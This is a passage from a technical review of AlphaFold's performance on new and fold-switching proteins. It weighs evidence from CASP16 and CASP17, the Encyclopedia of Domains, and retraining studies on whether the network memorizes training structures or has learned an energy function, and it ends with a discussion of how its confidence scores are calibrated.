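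The filter removes close relatives of the training proteins but not familiar folds. A new globin with 25% sequence identity to myoglobin would stay in the test, even though the training data contain many globins. If new folds were as rare as in CATH's latest batch, the 3,144 chains would include about 12 of them. Removing close relatives probably raises the share of new folds, but even 120 would be only 4% of the set, so AlphaFold could fail on all of them with little effect on the median.

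Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 separately on new folds and report that its high accuracy extends to them. They describe this test in the paper's supplement. The main text mentions the result only briefly, without a similarity limit, sample size or score. That is enough to support the claim that AlphaFold 2 can predict new folds, but not to estimate how often it does.

AlphaFold 2 correctly packed the domains of a 2,180-residue viral polymerase from CASP14 without human intervention. Jumper and colleagues, who chose this example for their paper, describe the protein as having no structural homologs, but its individual domains may still have known folds.

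### CASP16: no fold missed

CASP's blind tests give more independent evidence. In CASP16, held in 2024, 125 expert groups and 36 automated servers predicted the structures of single protein chains. Most of the groups that described their methods used AlphaFold 2, and nearly half used AlphaFold 3.

In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the main round's targets into 74 units, each a domain or a group of domains whose arrangement most predictors got right. For every unit, at least one model had the right fold, and they call single-domain fold prediction nearly solved. For one unit, though, only a few models from a handful of groups had the right fold, and a biologist who had run AlphaFold once would probably have got the wrong fold.

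The result is also weak evidence about new folds specifically. Early CASPs scored new folds as a separate category, and later ones instead divided targets by whether they had templates. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15 (2023)* reports that assessors dropped that division in 2022 because AlphaFold 2 had done so well. If CASP16 had six new folds, as many as the assessors found among the hard domains of CASP13, a method that fails on 39% of new folds would still get all six right about 5% of the time. A perfect record on six therefore can't rule out a substantial failure rate.

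Yuan and colleagues found no significant correlation between template availability and model quality. They searched for templates by sequence profile, as AlphaFold 2 does, so the comparison measures the benefit of having a homolog with a solved structure, not of having a familiar fold. Predictions tended to be better with deeper alignments, but not in proportion to the depth.

The assessors then examined the units that most groups predicted poorly for their size:

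| Unit | Protein | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| T1207-D1 | Fragment of a bird virus protein | The fragment folds differently from the full protein |
| T1267s1-D1 | Part of SPARDA, a bacterial defence complex | A loop changes shape when it binds a partner |
| Four units of T1271 | Parts of an RNA-editing complex | Their shape depends on their partners |
| T1228-D3, T1228-D4 | SprA, an enzyme that inserts DNA into genomes | Slightly bent helices, which most groups predicted as straight |
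| T1226-D1 | Fragment of a turkey virus protein | A flexible loop, which many groups predicted as a helix |
| T1220s1-D1 | Part of a larger complex | The experimental structure may be poor |

None of these causes is simply that the networks had not trained on the fold, though T1207-D1 comes closest to that case. The virus cuts one long protein into working pieces, but the experimenters' fragment spans one of the cut sites and ends partway through the next piece. In the experimental structure, a segment that is probably helical in the complete protein folds back and joins a β-sheet. Most groups predicted a long helix. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the truncation changed the fold and that current methods are insensitive to truncation. If so, the networks predicted the structure of the natural protein rather than that of the fragment, which does not occur in nature.

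Yuan and colleagues suggest that the bent helices are hard to predict because the training data favour regular, well-ordered structures. The homologs in the alignment may also have biased the networks towards straight helices, since a related CASP16 target lacks the bends. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, likewise consider the backbones of single domains largely solved, but local details, irregular regions and the effects of mutations still difficult.

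### CASP17: harder proteins, but not necessarily new folds

CASP (2026) says the results of CASP16 suggest a plateau. For CASP17, which released its targets between late April and the end of July 2026, the organizers therefore asked experimenters for proteins that current methods handle badly. For single chains, they wanted viral proteins, membrane proteins, very large proteins and proteins with shallow alignments. Ronan Keegan, who led the study of crystal structures that predictions could not solve, was the assessor for difficult proteins and complexes.

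New folds were not on the list. Some targets may have them, but CASP17 mainly tests the weakness caused by a lack of evolutionary information.

The meeting in Rome opened on 30 November 2026, and the organizers had scheduled the assessment for release a day earlier. On the opening day, 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin had placed first for single chains in both combined score and overall accuracy. Their source was the supercomputing center. Wei Zheng, who leads the team at Nankai, also led the work on deeper alignments that raised AlphaFold 2's accuracy on difficult CASP domains. The team's new system, EnsembleFold, gathers more evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models.

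This suggests that extra sequences and careful selection still help in 2026. But a ranking only compares teams, so the best team could still have missed several folds.

### New folds among 365 million predicted domains

AlphaFold 2's predictions are a much larger source of possible new folds. DeepMind and EMBL-EBI have published its models of more than 200 million proteins in the AlphaFold database. In *Exploring structural diversity across the protein universe with The Encyclopedia of Domains*, Lau, Bordin and colleagues split these models into domains with three programs and kept those on which at least two agreed. This gave nearly 365 million domains, or 324 million after they removed proteins with identical sequences.

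Lau and colleagues grouped the 324 million domains into about 121 million clusters at 50% sequence identity and searched for similar structures in CATH. Clusters with at least one match contained nearly 80% of the domains, while 41 million clusters had no match. After removing poor models and searching further, they had 7,427 clusters that looked well folded but unlike any known fold. They set aside another 6,433 with highly repetitive, symmetric shapes, such as a propeller with 11 blades.

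A domain without a match may have a new fold, it may be a very distant relative of a known domain, or its predicted structure may be wrong. Lau and colleagues say there is no exact boundary between a new fold and a highly divergent version of an old one, so they ranked the 7,427 candidates by novelty.

In *Using evolutionary context to classify difficult protein folds*, Pei, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) looked for distant relatives among the same candidates. They used slower but more sensitive searches that combine structure with sequence profiles, and they divided the proteins into domains by a different method. Of the 8,044 domains that overlapped a candidate, they confidently assigned 2,490 (31%) to known evolutionary groups. About 60% remained unassigned, and the rest were fragments or very simple shapes.

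Many of the disagreements are about where a domain begins and ends. In 888 of the 2,490 cases, the candidate was mostly a piece of a larger domain that Pei and colleagues recognized. One bacterial protein of about 370 residues contains a TIM barrel, a very common enzyme fold in which a ring of helices surrounds a ring of strands. Lau and colleagues' method separated 127 residues from the barrel and classed them as a new fold, while Pei and colleagues' method treated the whole protein as one TIM barrel with a large insertion. Both studies used the same AlphaFold model but drew different domain boundaries.

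Wrong predictions are harder to count, because there are no experimental structures to compare them with. The 7,427 candidates were drawn from 121 million clusters, so a large share could be mistakes even if AlphaFold 2 is right nearly all the time. If it gave a plausible but wrong structure with an unfamiliar fold for one cluster in 16,000, errors alone would produce about 7,500 candidates. The true error rate is unknown, and the quality filters remove many bad models.

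Repeated sequences in the database show that some models are unreliable. About 13 million sequences appear more than once, and for 42% of them, at least two of the models differ by more than 1 Å. In one case the difference was nearly 65 Å. Lau and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold 2 drew different random rows from a borderline alignment, or that the sequence databases changed between runs. When two models of a sequence differ so much, at least one is probably wrong, unless the protein takes both shapes.

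AlphaFold's errors could hide new folds as well as create false ones. Lau and colleagues find it reassuring that 80% of domains resemble known ones, because a network that often made mistakes would not produce so many recognizable structures. But a network that tended to force unfamiliar sequences into folds from its training data would also produce many matches. The count of candidate new folds could therefore be too high or too low.

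CATH's 479 hypothetical folds come from this work. Solving one of their structures experimentally would be a good test of AlphaFold 2, because the prediction came first. But the candidates are the network's more convincing predictions, so testing them would show how often a predicted new fold is real, not how many real new folds AlphaFold misses.

### Why AlphaFold often succeeds on designed proteins

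AlphaFold often predicts the structures of designed proteins well, even though their alignments usually contain little more than the query, which should make its predictions poor. Three properties of these proteins could explain the accuracy.

Designed proteins are unusually regular because designers tend to use straight helices, flat sheets and short loops, which are the easiest structures to plan and stabilize. The CASP16 results suggest that networks trained on the PDB tend to predict such regularity even where the real protein is irregular. This tendency caused errors in SprA, but it gives the right answer for a design with perfectly straight helices.

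New folds are also made of familiar local pieces. The withheld-fold experiments with OpenFold suggested that a network can reuse pieces of known folds, and the Caltech thesis gives some indication of how common such pieces are. It describes 800 artificial chains of 40 residues, generated with the protein language model ESM-2. Only 6% had a detectable sequence match among natural proteins, but 63% had a predicted structure that resembled one in the AlphaFold database. Short chains can fold in only a limited number of ways, so even a sequence unlike any natural one often has a familiar shape.

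A designed protein's sequence may indicate its structure more clearly than a natural one does. Designers choose every amino acid to favour one structure, while natural selection also preserves binding sites, flexibility and other functions that may conflict with stability. For example, a designed helix can have water-avoiding residues all along its buried side and charged ones all along the other. Yuan and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2 and 3 can also predict a small fraction of natural proteins accurately without an alignment, so some natural sequences also indicate their structure clearly enough.

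Selection makes AlphaFold look more accurate on designed proteins than it is. The designed proteins in the PDB are mostly those that folded as planned, and many groups now make only the designs whose predicted structures match the intended ones. When AlphaFold helped to choose a design, its correct prediction of that design is not independent evidence of its accuracy. Older designs were chosen without AlphaFold, but it may have trained on their structures.

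### Designs with folds unlike any natural one

Most designed proteins have folds that also occur in nature. AlphaFold could predict these by recognizing a fold from training, so designs with new folds are a better test. The Caltech thesis counts only 14 published designs whose folds are new to nature by the strictest measures: Top7, five made entirely of helices, and eight that combine helices and strands. Top7 is too old to be a test, but the papers on the other 13 came out in 2023 and 2024, so AlphaFold 2 almost certainly did not train on their experimental structures.

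If AlphaFold 2 needs to recognize the whole fold, it should fail on these 13 designs, but if regular geometry, familiar pieces or a clear sequence is enough, it should do about as well on them as on other designs. Success would not show which of the three mattered, since a good design has all of them. To separate them, researchers could design a new sequence for a natural protein with an irregular backbone and confirm its structure by experiment. If AlphaFold, given only a single sequence for each protein, predicted the redesigned one much better than the natural one, the clearer sequence would be the likely reason.

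The thesis describes a related experiment on 15 computer-generated folds with no match in CATH. The search that produced them joined and mutated short artificial chains for 200 rounds and favoured compact results. It also produced nearly 500 folds that CATH already contains. For each of the 15, the program ProteinMPNN designed 200 sequences to fit its backbone, and ESMFold predicted their structures without an alignment.

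For eight of the 15, the results clearly supported the intended fold, and the most stable predicted structures were generally closest to it. The results for the other seven were less convincing. One had several equally stable alternatives, and the sequences for another consistently led to a different structure, with a TM-score well below 0.5 to the intended one. ESMFold could therefore recover a new fold from a sequence designed for it in some cases, but not all.

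The failures may mean that ESMFold could not predict some of the new folds, or that those folds are physically unstable and it was right not to predict them. The thesis favours the second explanation, but none of these folds was tested in the laboratory. The successes are also uncertain evidence, because ESMFold had predicted the original 15 structures too. It could predict the same fold again even if no real protein would adopt it. Making a few of the 15 in the laboratory, including some that ESMFold failed to recover, would give evidence on both points.

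## Memorized structures or a learned energy function

AlphaFold often predicts a designed protein correctly even when the alignment contains little besides the protein's own sequence, so the network must use something other than coevolution. Researchers have two main explanations. One is that training gave the network an approximate energy function, a general way to score how well a sequence fits a structure. The other is that the network stored many of its training structures, or large pieces of them, in its weights and matches new sequences to them.

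The two accounts lead to the most different predictions for new folds. A good energy function would work on a fold that nobody has solved, because the same physics applies to every protein. Memorized structures would help only if the fold resembled one in the PDB. A network could also rely partly on each.

### Ranking decoys without an alignment

Anfinsen's experiments suggest that a protein's natural structure has the lowest free energy of all the shapes the chain can reach. Predicting it from physics therefore requires a way to score possible structures and a way to search an enormous number of them. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned to score structures without an alignment but needs one to search. In their view, coevolution brings the network close to the right structure, and the later layers then move downhill to the nearest energy minimum.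 Jumper and colleagues explain the threshold near 30 sequences in a similar way.

To test the scoring by itself, Roney and Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence, no alignment, and a decoy (a computer-made model of that protein, good or bad) in place of a template. They replaced the decoy's sequence with gaps and removed its side chains beyond the β-carbon, because the network became overconfident when the template's sequence matched the target's. They then scored each decoy by

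$$\text{score} = \text{pLDDT}\times\text{pTM}\times\text{TM}(\text{decoy},\text{output})$$

where pTM is the network's estimate of the TM-score of its own prediction. The last factor is necessary because the network can change the decoy. Suppose that pLDDT is 0.85 (on a scale of 0 to 1) and pTM is 0.80. If the output closely matches the decoy, with a TM-score of 0.95, the decoy's score is 0.65. If the network has turned a bad decoy into something quite different, with a TM-score of 0.5, the decoy's score is only 0.34, although the network is just as confident in its output.

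The test set had 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. The average rank correlation between this score and the decoys' true accuracy was 0.925, where 1 is a perfect ranking. DeepAccNet, a network built to judge models, reached 0.831, and the energy function of the modelling program Rosetta reached 0.760. AlphaFold's advantage was smaller for picking the best decoy. Its top-ranked decoy had an average TM-score of 0.933, against 0.917 for DeepAccNet and 0.901 for Rosetta. AlphaFold's ranking also beat every method entered in the model-ranking contest at CASP14.

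Without an alignment or a template, AlphaFold 2 predicted structures for the 133 proteins with an average TM-score of only 0.408. The network could recognize good structures that it could not find, as the proposal predicts. To supply a search, Roney and Ovchinnikov used one copy of AlphaFold to generate candidate structures and a second to score them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This improved the TM-score by more than 0.1 for 50 of 123 proteins, though the search sometimes got stuck at poor structures.

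These results don't rule out memorization. All 133 proteins had solved structures, and AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on most of them, so it might have scored each decoy by its resemblance to a stored structure. It averaged only 0.408 without a template, so it could not easily retrieve those structures, but a partial memory might be enough to recognize them. The CASP14 result is better evidence against memorization because experimenters solved those structures after the training cut-off, though many of the targets had familiar folds.

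The test also doesn't show how precise the scoring is. A function could rank thousands of models from terrible to nearly perfect and still fail to identify the better of two well-packed structures.

### Proteins with two folds

Fold-switching proteins present that choice because they adopt two different folds, often in response to a change in temperature or the binding of a partner. Lee and Porter's *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* estimates that perhaps 4–5% of all proteins switch folds. RfaH, for example, regulates how bacteria copy genes into RNA. Its C-terminal domain, the last part of the chain, is normally a pair of helices packed against the rest of the protein. When RfaH binds RNA polymerase and a particular stretch of DNA, the domain turns into a β-sheet.

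In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) collected 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both folds of every protein were in the PDB before DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2.3.1, the version they mainly used, and AlphaFold 3 had probably trained on both folds of 78. They counted a protein as a success if the models matched both folds with a TM-score above 0.6 over the region that switches.

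| Method | Proteins with both folds predicted, out of 92 |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2.3.1, standard settings | 11 |
| AlphaFold-Multimer | 12 |
| AlphaFold 3, with binding partners where possible | 7 |
| SPEACH_AF (hides chosen alignment columns) | 7 |
| AF-Cluster (runs AlphaFold 2 on groups of similar sequences) | 18 |
| All methods combined | 32 |

The combined success rate was 35%, from more than 280,000 models. This is a problem for both accounts, because either a good energy function or a network that had stored its training structures should have found both folds. Some failures occurred even though the alignments contained information about both folds. An earlier analysis by the same group, led by Lauren Porter at the US National Institutes of Health, had found coevolution specific to each fold in 56 of the proteins, and AlphaFold 2 missed one of the folds in 35 of those.

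The confidence scores ranked wrong models too highly. About 30% of AF-Cluster's structures matched neither known fold, but the share was nearly 70% among the top-ranked ones. AF-Cluster produced the less common fold for 18 proteins, but it appeared in a high-confidence model for only 7 of them.

Chakravarty and colleagues also ran Roney and Ovchinnikov's test on 76 of the proteins, using each protein's two experimental structures as the candidates. AlphaFold 2 scored the more stable fold higher 50% of the time, no better than chance.

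This is much harder than ranking decoys. At equilibrium, the ratio between the populations of two folds A and B depends on the difference in their free energies:

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\Delta G/RT}$$

At room temperature $RT$ is about 0.6 kcal/mol, so a difference of 1.4 kcal/mol makes fold A ten times as common as fold B. The gap must be modest in a fold switcher, because binding a partner or changing the temperature can reverse it. The network also didn't receive the partner as input. The result shows that any energy function in AlphaFold 2 is too coarse to distinguish folds this close in energy, but it could still distinguish a correct fold from a badly wrong one.

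### Signs of stored structures

Chakravarty and colleagues found more direct signs of memory in RfaH. On the first pass through the network, ColabFold predicted the β-sheet form of the C-terminal domain, the form supported by coevolution in the alignment. With each recycle the domain became more helical. ColabFold draws a new sample of the alignment for each recycle, so they ran each sample through the network in a single pass without recycling. Every sample gave the sheet, so the helices came from something other than the alignment.

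The energy account can explain this. The helical form is more stable in the whole protein, so a network that started from the sheet and moved downhill in energy would end at the helices. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Given only the sequence of the C-terminal domain, ColabFold produced helices in all 25 models, but experiments show that the isolated domain folds into a sheet. The network had reproduced the shape the domain has in the crystal structure of the whole protein, where the rest of the chain holds it in place.

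The human immune protein XCL1 switches between a single-chain fold and a different fold that forms a dimer. AlphaFold 2 predicted the dimer correctly from the sequence alone in one pass, but not in any run with an alignment. Chakravarty and colleagues attribute this to memorization, but a learned energy function could also have produced the correct prediction. XCL1 is therefore weaker evidence of memorization than RfaH, where the prediction was wrong in a way that matches a training structure.

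AlphaFold 3 made a different mistake with XCL1. It predicted a dimer that differed from the real one by more than 16 Å. The predicted dimer had almost the same contacts as the single-chain fold, except that some ran between the two chains. The pair representation records which residues touch, and two very different structures can have nearly the same contacts.

### Seven proteins outside the training set

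Chakravarty and colleagues then generated about 280,000 more models for seven proteins whose second structure was not in the training data, and counted one success.

Five of the seven proteins were distant relatives of RfaH that experiments had shown to switch folds, each less than 35% identical to it. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 predicted the helical form for only one, the relative closest to the RfaH in the PDB. AF-Cluster produced helices for four, but always with an average pLDDT of 50 or less, and it did the same for two relatives that don't switch. The sixth protein was Sa1, a designed 95-residue protein that switches between a three-helix bundle and a mixed fold as the temperature changes. Of AF-Cluster's models, 98.8% had the mixed fold and none had the bundle.

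The seventh, BCCIP, is the most relevant to new folds. This human DNA-repair protein comes in two forms, α and β, whose sequences are about 80% identical and differ by one swapped segment near the end of the chain. Their structures differ by more than 12 Å. BCCIPα's fold is unlike any other in the PDB (the nearest match differs by about 10 Å), and its structure became public only in 2023. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both predicted BCCIPβ's structure for BCCIPα, even when the input included the protein that BCCIPα binds in the experimental structure. Of the 3,755 models AF-Cluster generated, 54% had the β structure and none had the α structure.

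The failure is consistent with memorization, since BCCIPβ was probably in the training data. But the alignment may also have contributed. BCCIPβ occurs widely among animals, plants and fungi, while BCCIPα occurs only in primates and a few other species. Most of the homologs a search finds for BCCIPα therefore probably have the β fold, and their coevolution would favor that fold. A network with no stored structures could make the same mistake. It is also possible that BCCIPα takes the β fold when it is alone, since its only experimental structure includes the partner.

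Researchers could use the decoy test to distinguish between these causes. They could give AlphaFold 2 the BCCIPα sequence, no alignment, and each of the two experimental structures in turn as a template. If the network scored the α structure higher, the alignment would be the more likely cause.

*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) describes similar cases. Pro-interleukin-18, the precursor of a human immune protein, has 36 extra residues, and its structure differs from the mature form's by more than 12 Å, but AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 confidently predict the mature form. Both also gave DZZB, a reconstructed ancestor of proteins involved in reading genes, the fold of a close relative instead of its own. All of these proteins have a relative in the PDB with a different fold, and the network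 copied that fold.

### Retraining without the second conformation

Researchers can test the memory account by retraining. If AlphaFold 2 recalls alternative conformations from its training data, a network with the same design should fail on conformations withheld from its own training.

Bryant and Noé (2024), in *Structure prediction of alternative protein conformations*, trained such a network, CFold. They sorted PDB structures into clusters whose members all had TM-scores of at least 0.8 with one another. When the same protein appeared in more than one cluster, they trained on one conformation and held out the others. They also removed templates, since a template could reveal the held-out structure. They took about 100 samples for each test protein, using random subsets of its alignment.

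CFold predicted the unseen conformation with a TM-score above 0.8 for 81 of 154 proteins, or 52%. Memory can't explain these successes. Most involved moderate changes, such as domains moving about a hinge or helices shifting within a domain. When the TM-score between the two conformations was 0.6 to 0.8, CFold succeeded for 78 of 138 proteins, the 57% that Lee and Porter quote. Only three successes involved larger changes. The test set contained just one fold switcher.

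Bryant and Noé also checked how CFold reached different conformations. If each subset of the alignment carried the coevolution of a particular conformation, the network's internal features should differ more when the predicted structures differ more, but they found no relationship (a correlation of 0.02). They suggest that the sampling is essentially random, with coevolution limiting the range of shapes, though they note that their similarity measure may have missed subtle differences. Random variation within one set of contacts can produce a hinge motion, which keeps most contacts intact, but a switch from helices to a sheet requires a different set.

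AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, was also less reliable for the alternative conformations. Its correlation with true accuracy was only 0.52, compared with above 0.9 on ordinary validation proteins.

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold-switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight fold-switching proteins, generating 1,300 to 4,300 structures for each. CFold had trained on only one fold of seven of these proteins and on both folds of the eighth. It correctly predicted all the folds in its training data but only one of the seven that were absent, in a variant of the bacterial clock protein KaiB. For that protein, it gave an incorrect structure slightly higher confidence. The original AlphaFold 2 had predicted both folds for seven of the eight proteins. Given the full alignment for RfaH, AlphaFold 2 predicts the helical form, while CFold,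 which never trained on that form, predicts the sheet.

This is the strongest evidence for memorization, but the withheld structures are not the only difference between CFold and AlphaFold 2. CFold also had less training data, and even on conformations from its training set, its single predictions reached a TM-score of 0.6 for only 155 of 234 test proteins. Schafer and Porter point out that OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 chains as with its full training set, and CFold had more than 50,000. But that comparison used average accuracy on ordinary proteins, and judging rare folds might need more data. They say the best test would be to retrain AlphaFold 2 on everything except these second folds, which would take a great deal of computing.

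### Does clustering the alignment supply the missing fold?

Other researchers have argued that AlphaFold 2 can predict alternative structures from coevolution if it receives the right part of the alignment. *Predicting multiple conformations via sequence clustering and AlphaFold2* (Wayment-Steele, Ojoawo and colleagues, 2024) introduced AF-Cluster on this basis. Some members of a protein family may prefer one fold and some the other, and a full alignment mixes their signals. Clustering the sequences by similarity might separate them. The method predicted both folds in three of the six fold-switching families tested.

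They also tested 12 variants of two small proteins, GA and GB, in which a few mutations can switch the fold. With the standard alignment, AlphaFold 2 produced no correct model for four of the variants. Clustering gave correct models for two of these.

A simpler approach is to give AlphaFold a random subset of the sequences in the alignment. *Predicting Relative Populations of Protein Conformations without a Physics Engine Using AlphaFold2* (Monteiro da Silva et al., 2023) used this approach to predict whether mutations would make the active state of a kinase, a type of signalling enzyme, more or less common, and was right in up to 80% of cases. This is some of the best support for the idea that AlphaFold learned an energy function, since how common each state is depends on its energy. But kinases are among the most heavily studied families in the PDB, in both active and inactive states, so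 the network was predicting shapes similar to those in its training data.

Schafer, Chakravarty and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence clustering confounds AlphaFold2*, compared clustering sequences with selecting them at random on RfaH. Clustering gave accurate models in 10 of 250 attempts (4%), and random selection in 5 of 21 (24%). If clustering worked by separating two coevolution signals, it should have done better than random selection. AF-Cluster also predicted a second fold for two KaiB proteins that have only one, and these wrong predictions had higher confidence than most of its correct KaiB predictions.

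In 2025, Wayment-Steele and colleagues replied with a shuffling experiment, described by Lee and Porter. The team started with the 12 clusters, out of 345, that reliably gave a correct fold of RfaH or of Mad2, a protein involved in cell division, and shuffled the residues within each column. In the toy alignment of arginines and glutamates, this would leave two of each residue in both columns but lose the pairing of opposite charges. AlphaFold 2 predicted the correct folds less often after the shuffling, and Wayment-Steele and colleagues concluded that the coevolution in the clusters matters.

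Lee and Porter replied in 2026 that the real question is whether AlphaFold must have trained on a fold to predict it from a cluster. They used CFold to generate 100 structures from each of the same 12 clusters, and none of the 1,200 matched the experimental structures. One cluster that supposedly carried the signal for RfaH's helices produced mostly beta sheet.

Both results can be right. AlphaFold 2 may use the pairing between columns as a cue to retrieve a structure it memorized in training, though the pairing alone would not be enough to specify the fold. This is plausible because many of the clusters contain ten sequences or fewer, too few to separate real contacts from chance correlations.

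CF-random, a newer method from Porter's group, makes practical use of this by sampling very few sequences from the alignment. *Fold-switching Proteins* (2025), a review, attributes its success to conservation patterns (which residues stay the same, rather than which change together) and reports that it outperforms the other AlphaFold-based methods for predicting multiple conformations. When CF-random's developers aligned Sa1 with a single relative that has the helical bundle, AlphaFold 2 predicted the bundle, which all of AF-Cluster's models had missed. The relative's structure was already in the PDB, so the network had connected a new sequence with a known structure.

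CF-random also predicted two recently solved forms of interleukin-6 in which two copies swap parts of their chains. These forms have essentially the same contacts as the single protein, but some of the contacts are between the copies. So the network can predict some unfamiliar arrangements by redistributing familiar contacts, which is also how AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong dimer for XCL1.

*SF-Cluster* (2026) groups homologs by predicted energetic frustration, meaning where a protein's local interactions are far from ideal, instead of by sequence similarity. In its tests, 39% of the models came within 3 Å of the intended structure, compared with 29% for AF-Cluster. It also recovered the second state of the enzyme adenylate kinase, which AF-Cluster did not. A better choice of sequences could improve either the coevolution signal or the retrieval of a stored structure, so the higher rate is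 consistent with both accounts.

AlphaFold 3 still has this problem despite its different design. According to Lee and Porter, a study from late 2025 found that changing one to three amino acids could switch the fold that AlphaFold 2 or AlphaFold 3 predicts for some proteins. A few mutations can also switch the fold of real proteins, as with GA and GB, but the predicted switches did not always match experiments. Lee and Porter also suspect that diffusion adds little variety because the Pairformer has largely fixed the fold before the diffusion module starts.

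Most of the evidence that AlphaFold memorized structures comes from Porter's group, which also develops a competing method. Bryant and Noé's work is independent of that group, as is the support for a limit on large changes.

### Coevolution as a ceiling

*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (Outeiral, 2026) applies a similar criticism to the whole field. Outeiral, a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that progress has slowed because the networks depend on coevolution, which sets a hard limit on how far they can improve. The coevolutionary signal is strong within single proteins, weaker between proteins, and almost absent between a protein and a drug. Most proteins are variations on ones the network has trained on, so what looks like knowledge of physics is largely what Outeiral calls "protein genealogy".

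One test used CDK2, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ATP. Researchers changed every residue in the binding pocket to glycine, which has no side chain to hold the ATP. AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks still placed ATP in the same spot. They also did so when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky phenylalanines, although the atoms then overlapped. A network that had learned a working energy function for binding would have changed its prediction in both cases.

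But Outeiral, citing Roney and Ovchinnikov's work, suggests that the learned energy function is good enough when there are few shapes to search, as with the regular folds of designed proteins or the handful of loops that vary between antibodies. On this view, coevolution mainly narrows the search, and the ceiling appears where coevolution can't do so.

The largest counter-example is IsoDDE, which roughly doubled AlphaFold 3's success on unfamiliar complexes. Doubling success on the hardest cases is a large gain for what Outeiral considers an incremental improvement. If extra training data alone can produce that gain, the limit on performance is higher than the essay implies.

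### From two-state proteins to new folds

The fold-switching results probably understate how well AlphaFold can predict a new fold for a natural protein with many homologs. A fold switcher's second fold competes with a dominant coevolution signal for the first fold and with training structures that show it. A protein from a large family with no solved member has neither problem, and its homologs are all evidence for the same unfamiliar fold. OpenFold kept much of its accuracy on withheld folds under these conditions. CFold's failures on second folds are consistent with this, because the strongest signal in its input alignment was usually for the other fold.

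The results apply much more directly when the new fold belongs to a protein with a solved relative. BCCIPα and pro-interleukin-18 both have sequences that resemble those of familiar proteins, so a user who checked only for homologs and solved relatives would expect an easy prediction. Such cases may be rare, but nobody knows how rare, because experimenters have less reason to solve the structure of a protein that AlphaFold predicts with confidence.

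If a protein has a new fold and almost no homologs, AlphaFold cannot get the fold from coevolution or a memorized structure, so any success must come from general rules about how sequences fit structures. The decoy test suggests that AlphaFold 2 has learned some of these rules, but its poor predictions without an alignment or template show that they are rarely enough to find the structure. None of the fold-switching experiments tested this case cleanly. Sa1 comes closest to lacking an evolutionary history, but both of its folds were already common in the PDB.

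## Confidence scores on unfamiliar proteins

AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 both gave BCCIPα the wrong fold, although its homologs and solved relatives suggested it would be easy to predict. Without an experimental structure, a user has to judge a predicted structure by its confidence scores: pLDDT, the predicted aligned error (PAE) and the predicted TM-score (pTM). All three are accurate on average for recently solved proteins, but most of those proteins resemble ones in the training data.

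### How AlphaFold estimates its own error

During training, the developers can compare each prediction with the experimental structure and calculate the true lDDT of every residue. A small network learns to estimate that value from the residue's final features in the structure module. It assigns a probability $p_{ib}$ to each of 50 ranges between 0 and 100, and pLDDT is the average of the range centres $c_b$, weighted by those probabilities:

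$$\text{pLDDT}_i = \sum_{b=1}^{50} p_{ib}\,c_b$$

A residue with a 60% chance of an lDDT near 91 and a 40% chance of one near 51 has a pLDDT of 75. A residue that is almost certain to have an lDDT near 75 gets the same score. A pLDDT of 75 can therefore mean that a residue's predicted position is probably moderately accurate, or that it could be either good or bad.

PAE uses the same comparison as the training loss FAPE. Suppose that we overlay the prediction on the experimental structure using only the backbone frame of residue $i$. The aligned error is then the distance between the two positions of residue $j$'s α-carbon. A linear layer converts the pair representation into probabilities for 64 ranges of this error. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, gives the ranges as 0.5 Å wide, with the last one also covering everything beyond 32 Å. If $\Delta_b$ is the centre of range $b$, then

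$$\text{PAE}_{ij} = \sum_{b=1}^{64} p_{ijb}\,\Delta_b, \qquad \text{pTM} = \max_i\;\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\sum_{b=1}^{64}\frac{p_{ijb}}{1+(\Delta_b/d_0)^2}$$

AlphaFold calculates pTM with the TM-score formula, using probabilities in place of measured distances. It computes the score for an alignment on each residue in turn and keeps the highest.

Suppose a protein has two domains of 100 residues each, with an expected error of 1 Å within a domain and 15 Å between domains. For 200 residues, $d_0$ is about 5.3 Å, so a residue in the same domain contributes 0.97 to the pTM and one in the other domain contributes 0.11. The pTM is their average, 0.54. Every residue could still have a pLDDT of 95, because lDDT ignores distances beyond 15 Å and hardly changes when a whole domain moves.

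A low pTM doesn't always mean a bad model, because the score averages over disordered residues as well as folded ones. A perfectly predicted domain attached to an equally long disordered tail may have a pTM of only about 0.5. The same averaging affects ipTM, the score for the interface between chains. When Dunbrack predicted the complex of the signalling protein KRAS with a domain of its partner RAF1, the ipTM was 0.9. Adding 120 disordered residues to each chain lowered it to 0.59, although the predicted interface was the same.

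AlphaFold 3 also reports all three scores, but calculates pLDDT for each atom. Its diffusion module trains on one denoising step at a time, which doesn't produce a finished structure to compare with experiment. The developers therefore ran a shortened version of the full denoising process during training to produce complete structures for the confidence network to score.

### Calibration on recent structures

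A score is calibrated if predictions with a pLDDT of 80 have an average lDDT of 80. Jumper and colleagues tested this on 10,795 PDB chains released after the training cut-off. The best-fitting line was lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17, so a chain with a pLDDT of 90 had an expected lDDT of 88.6. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains. The correlation between pTM and the true TM-score was 0.85.

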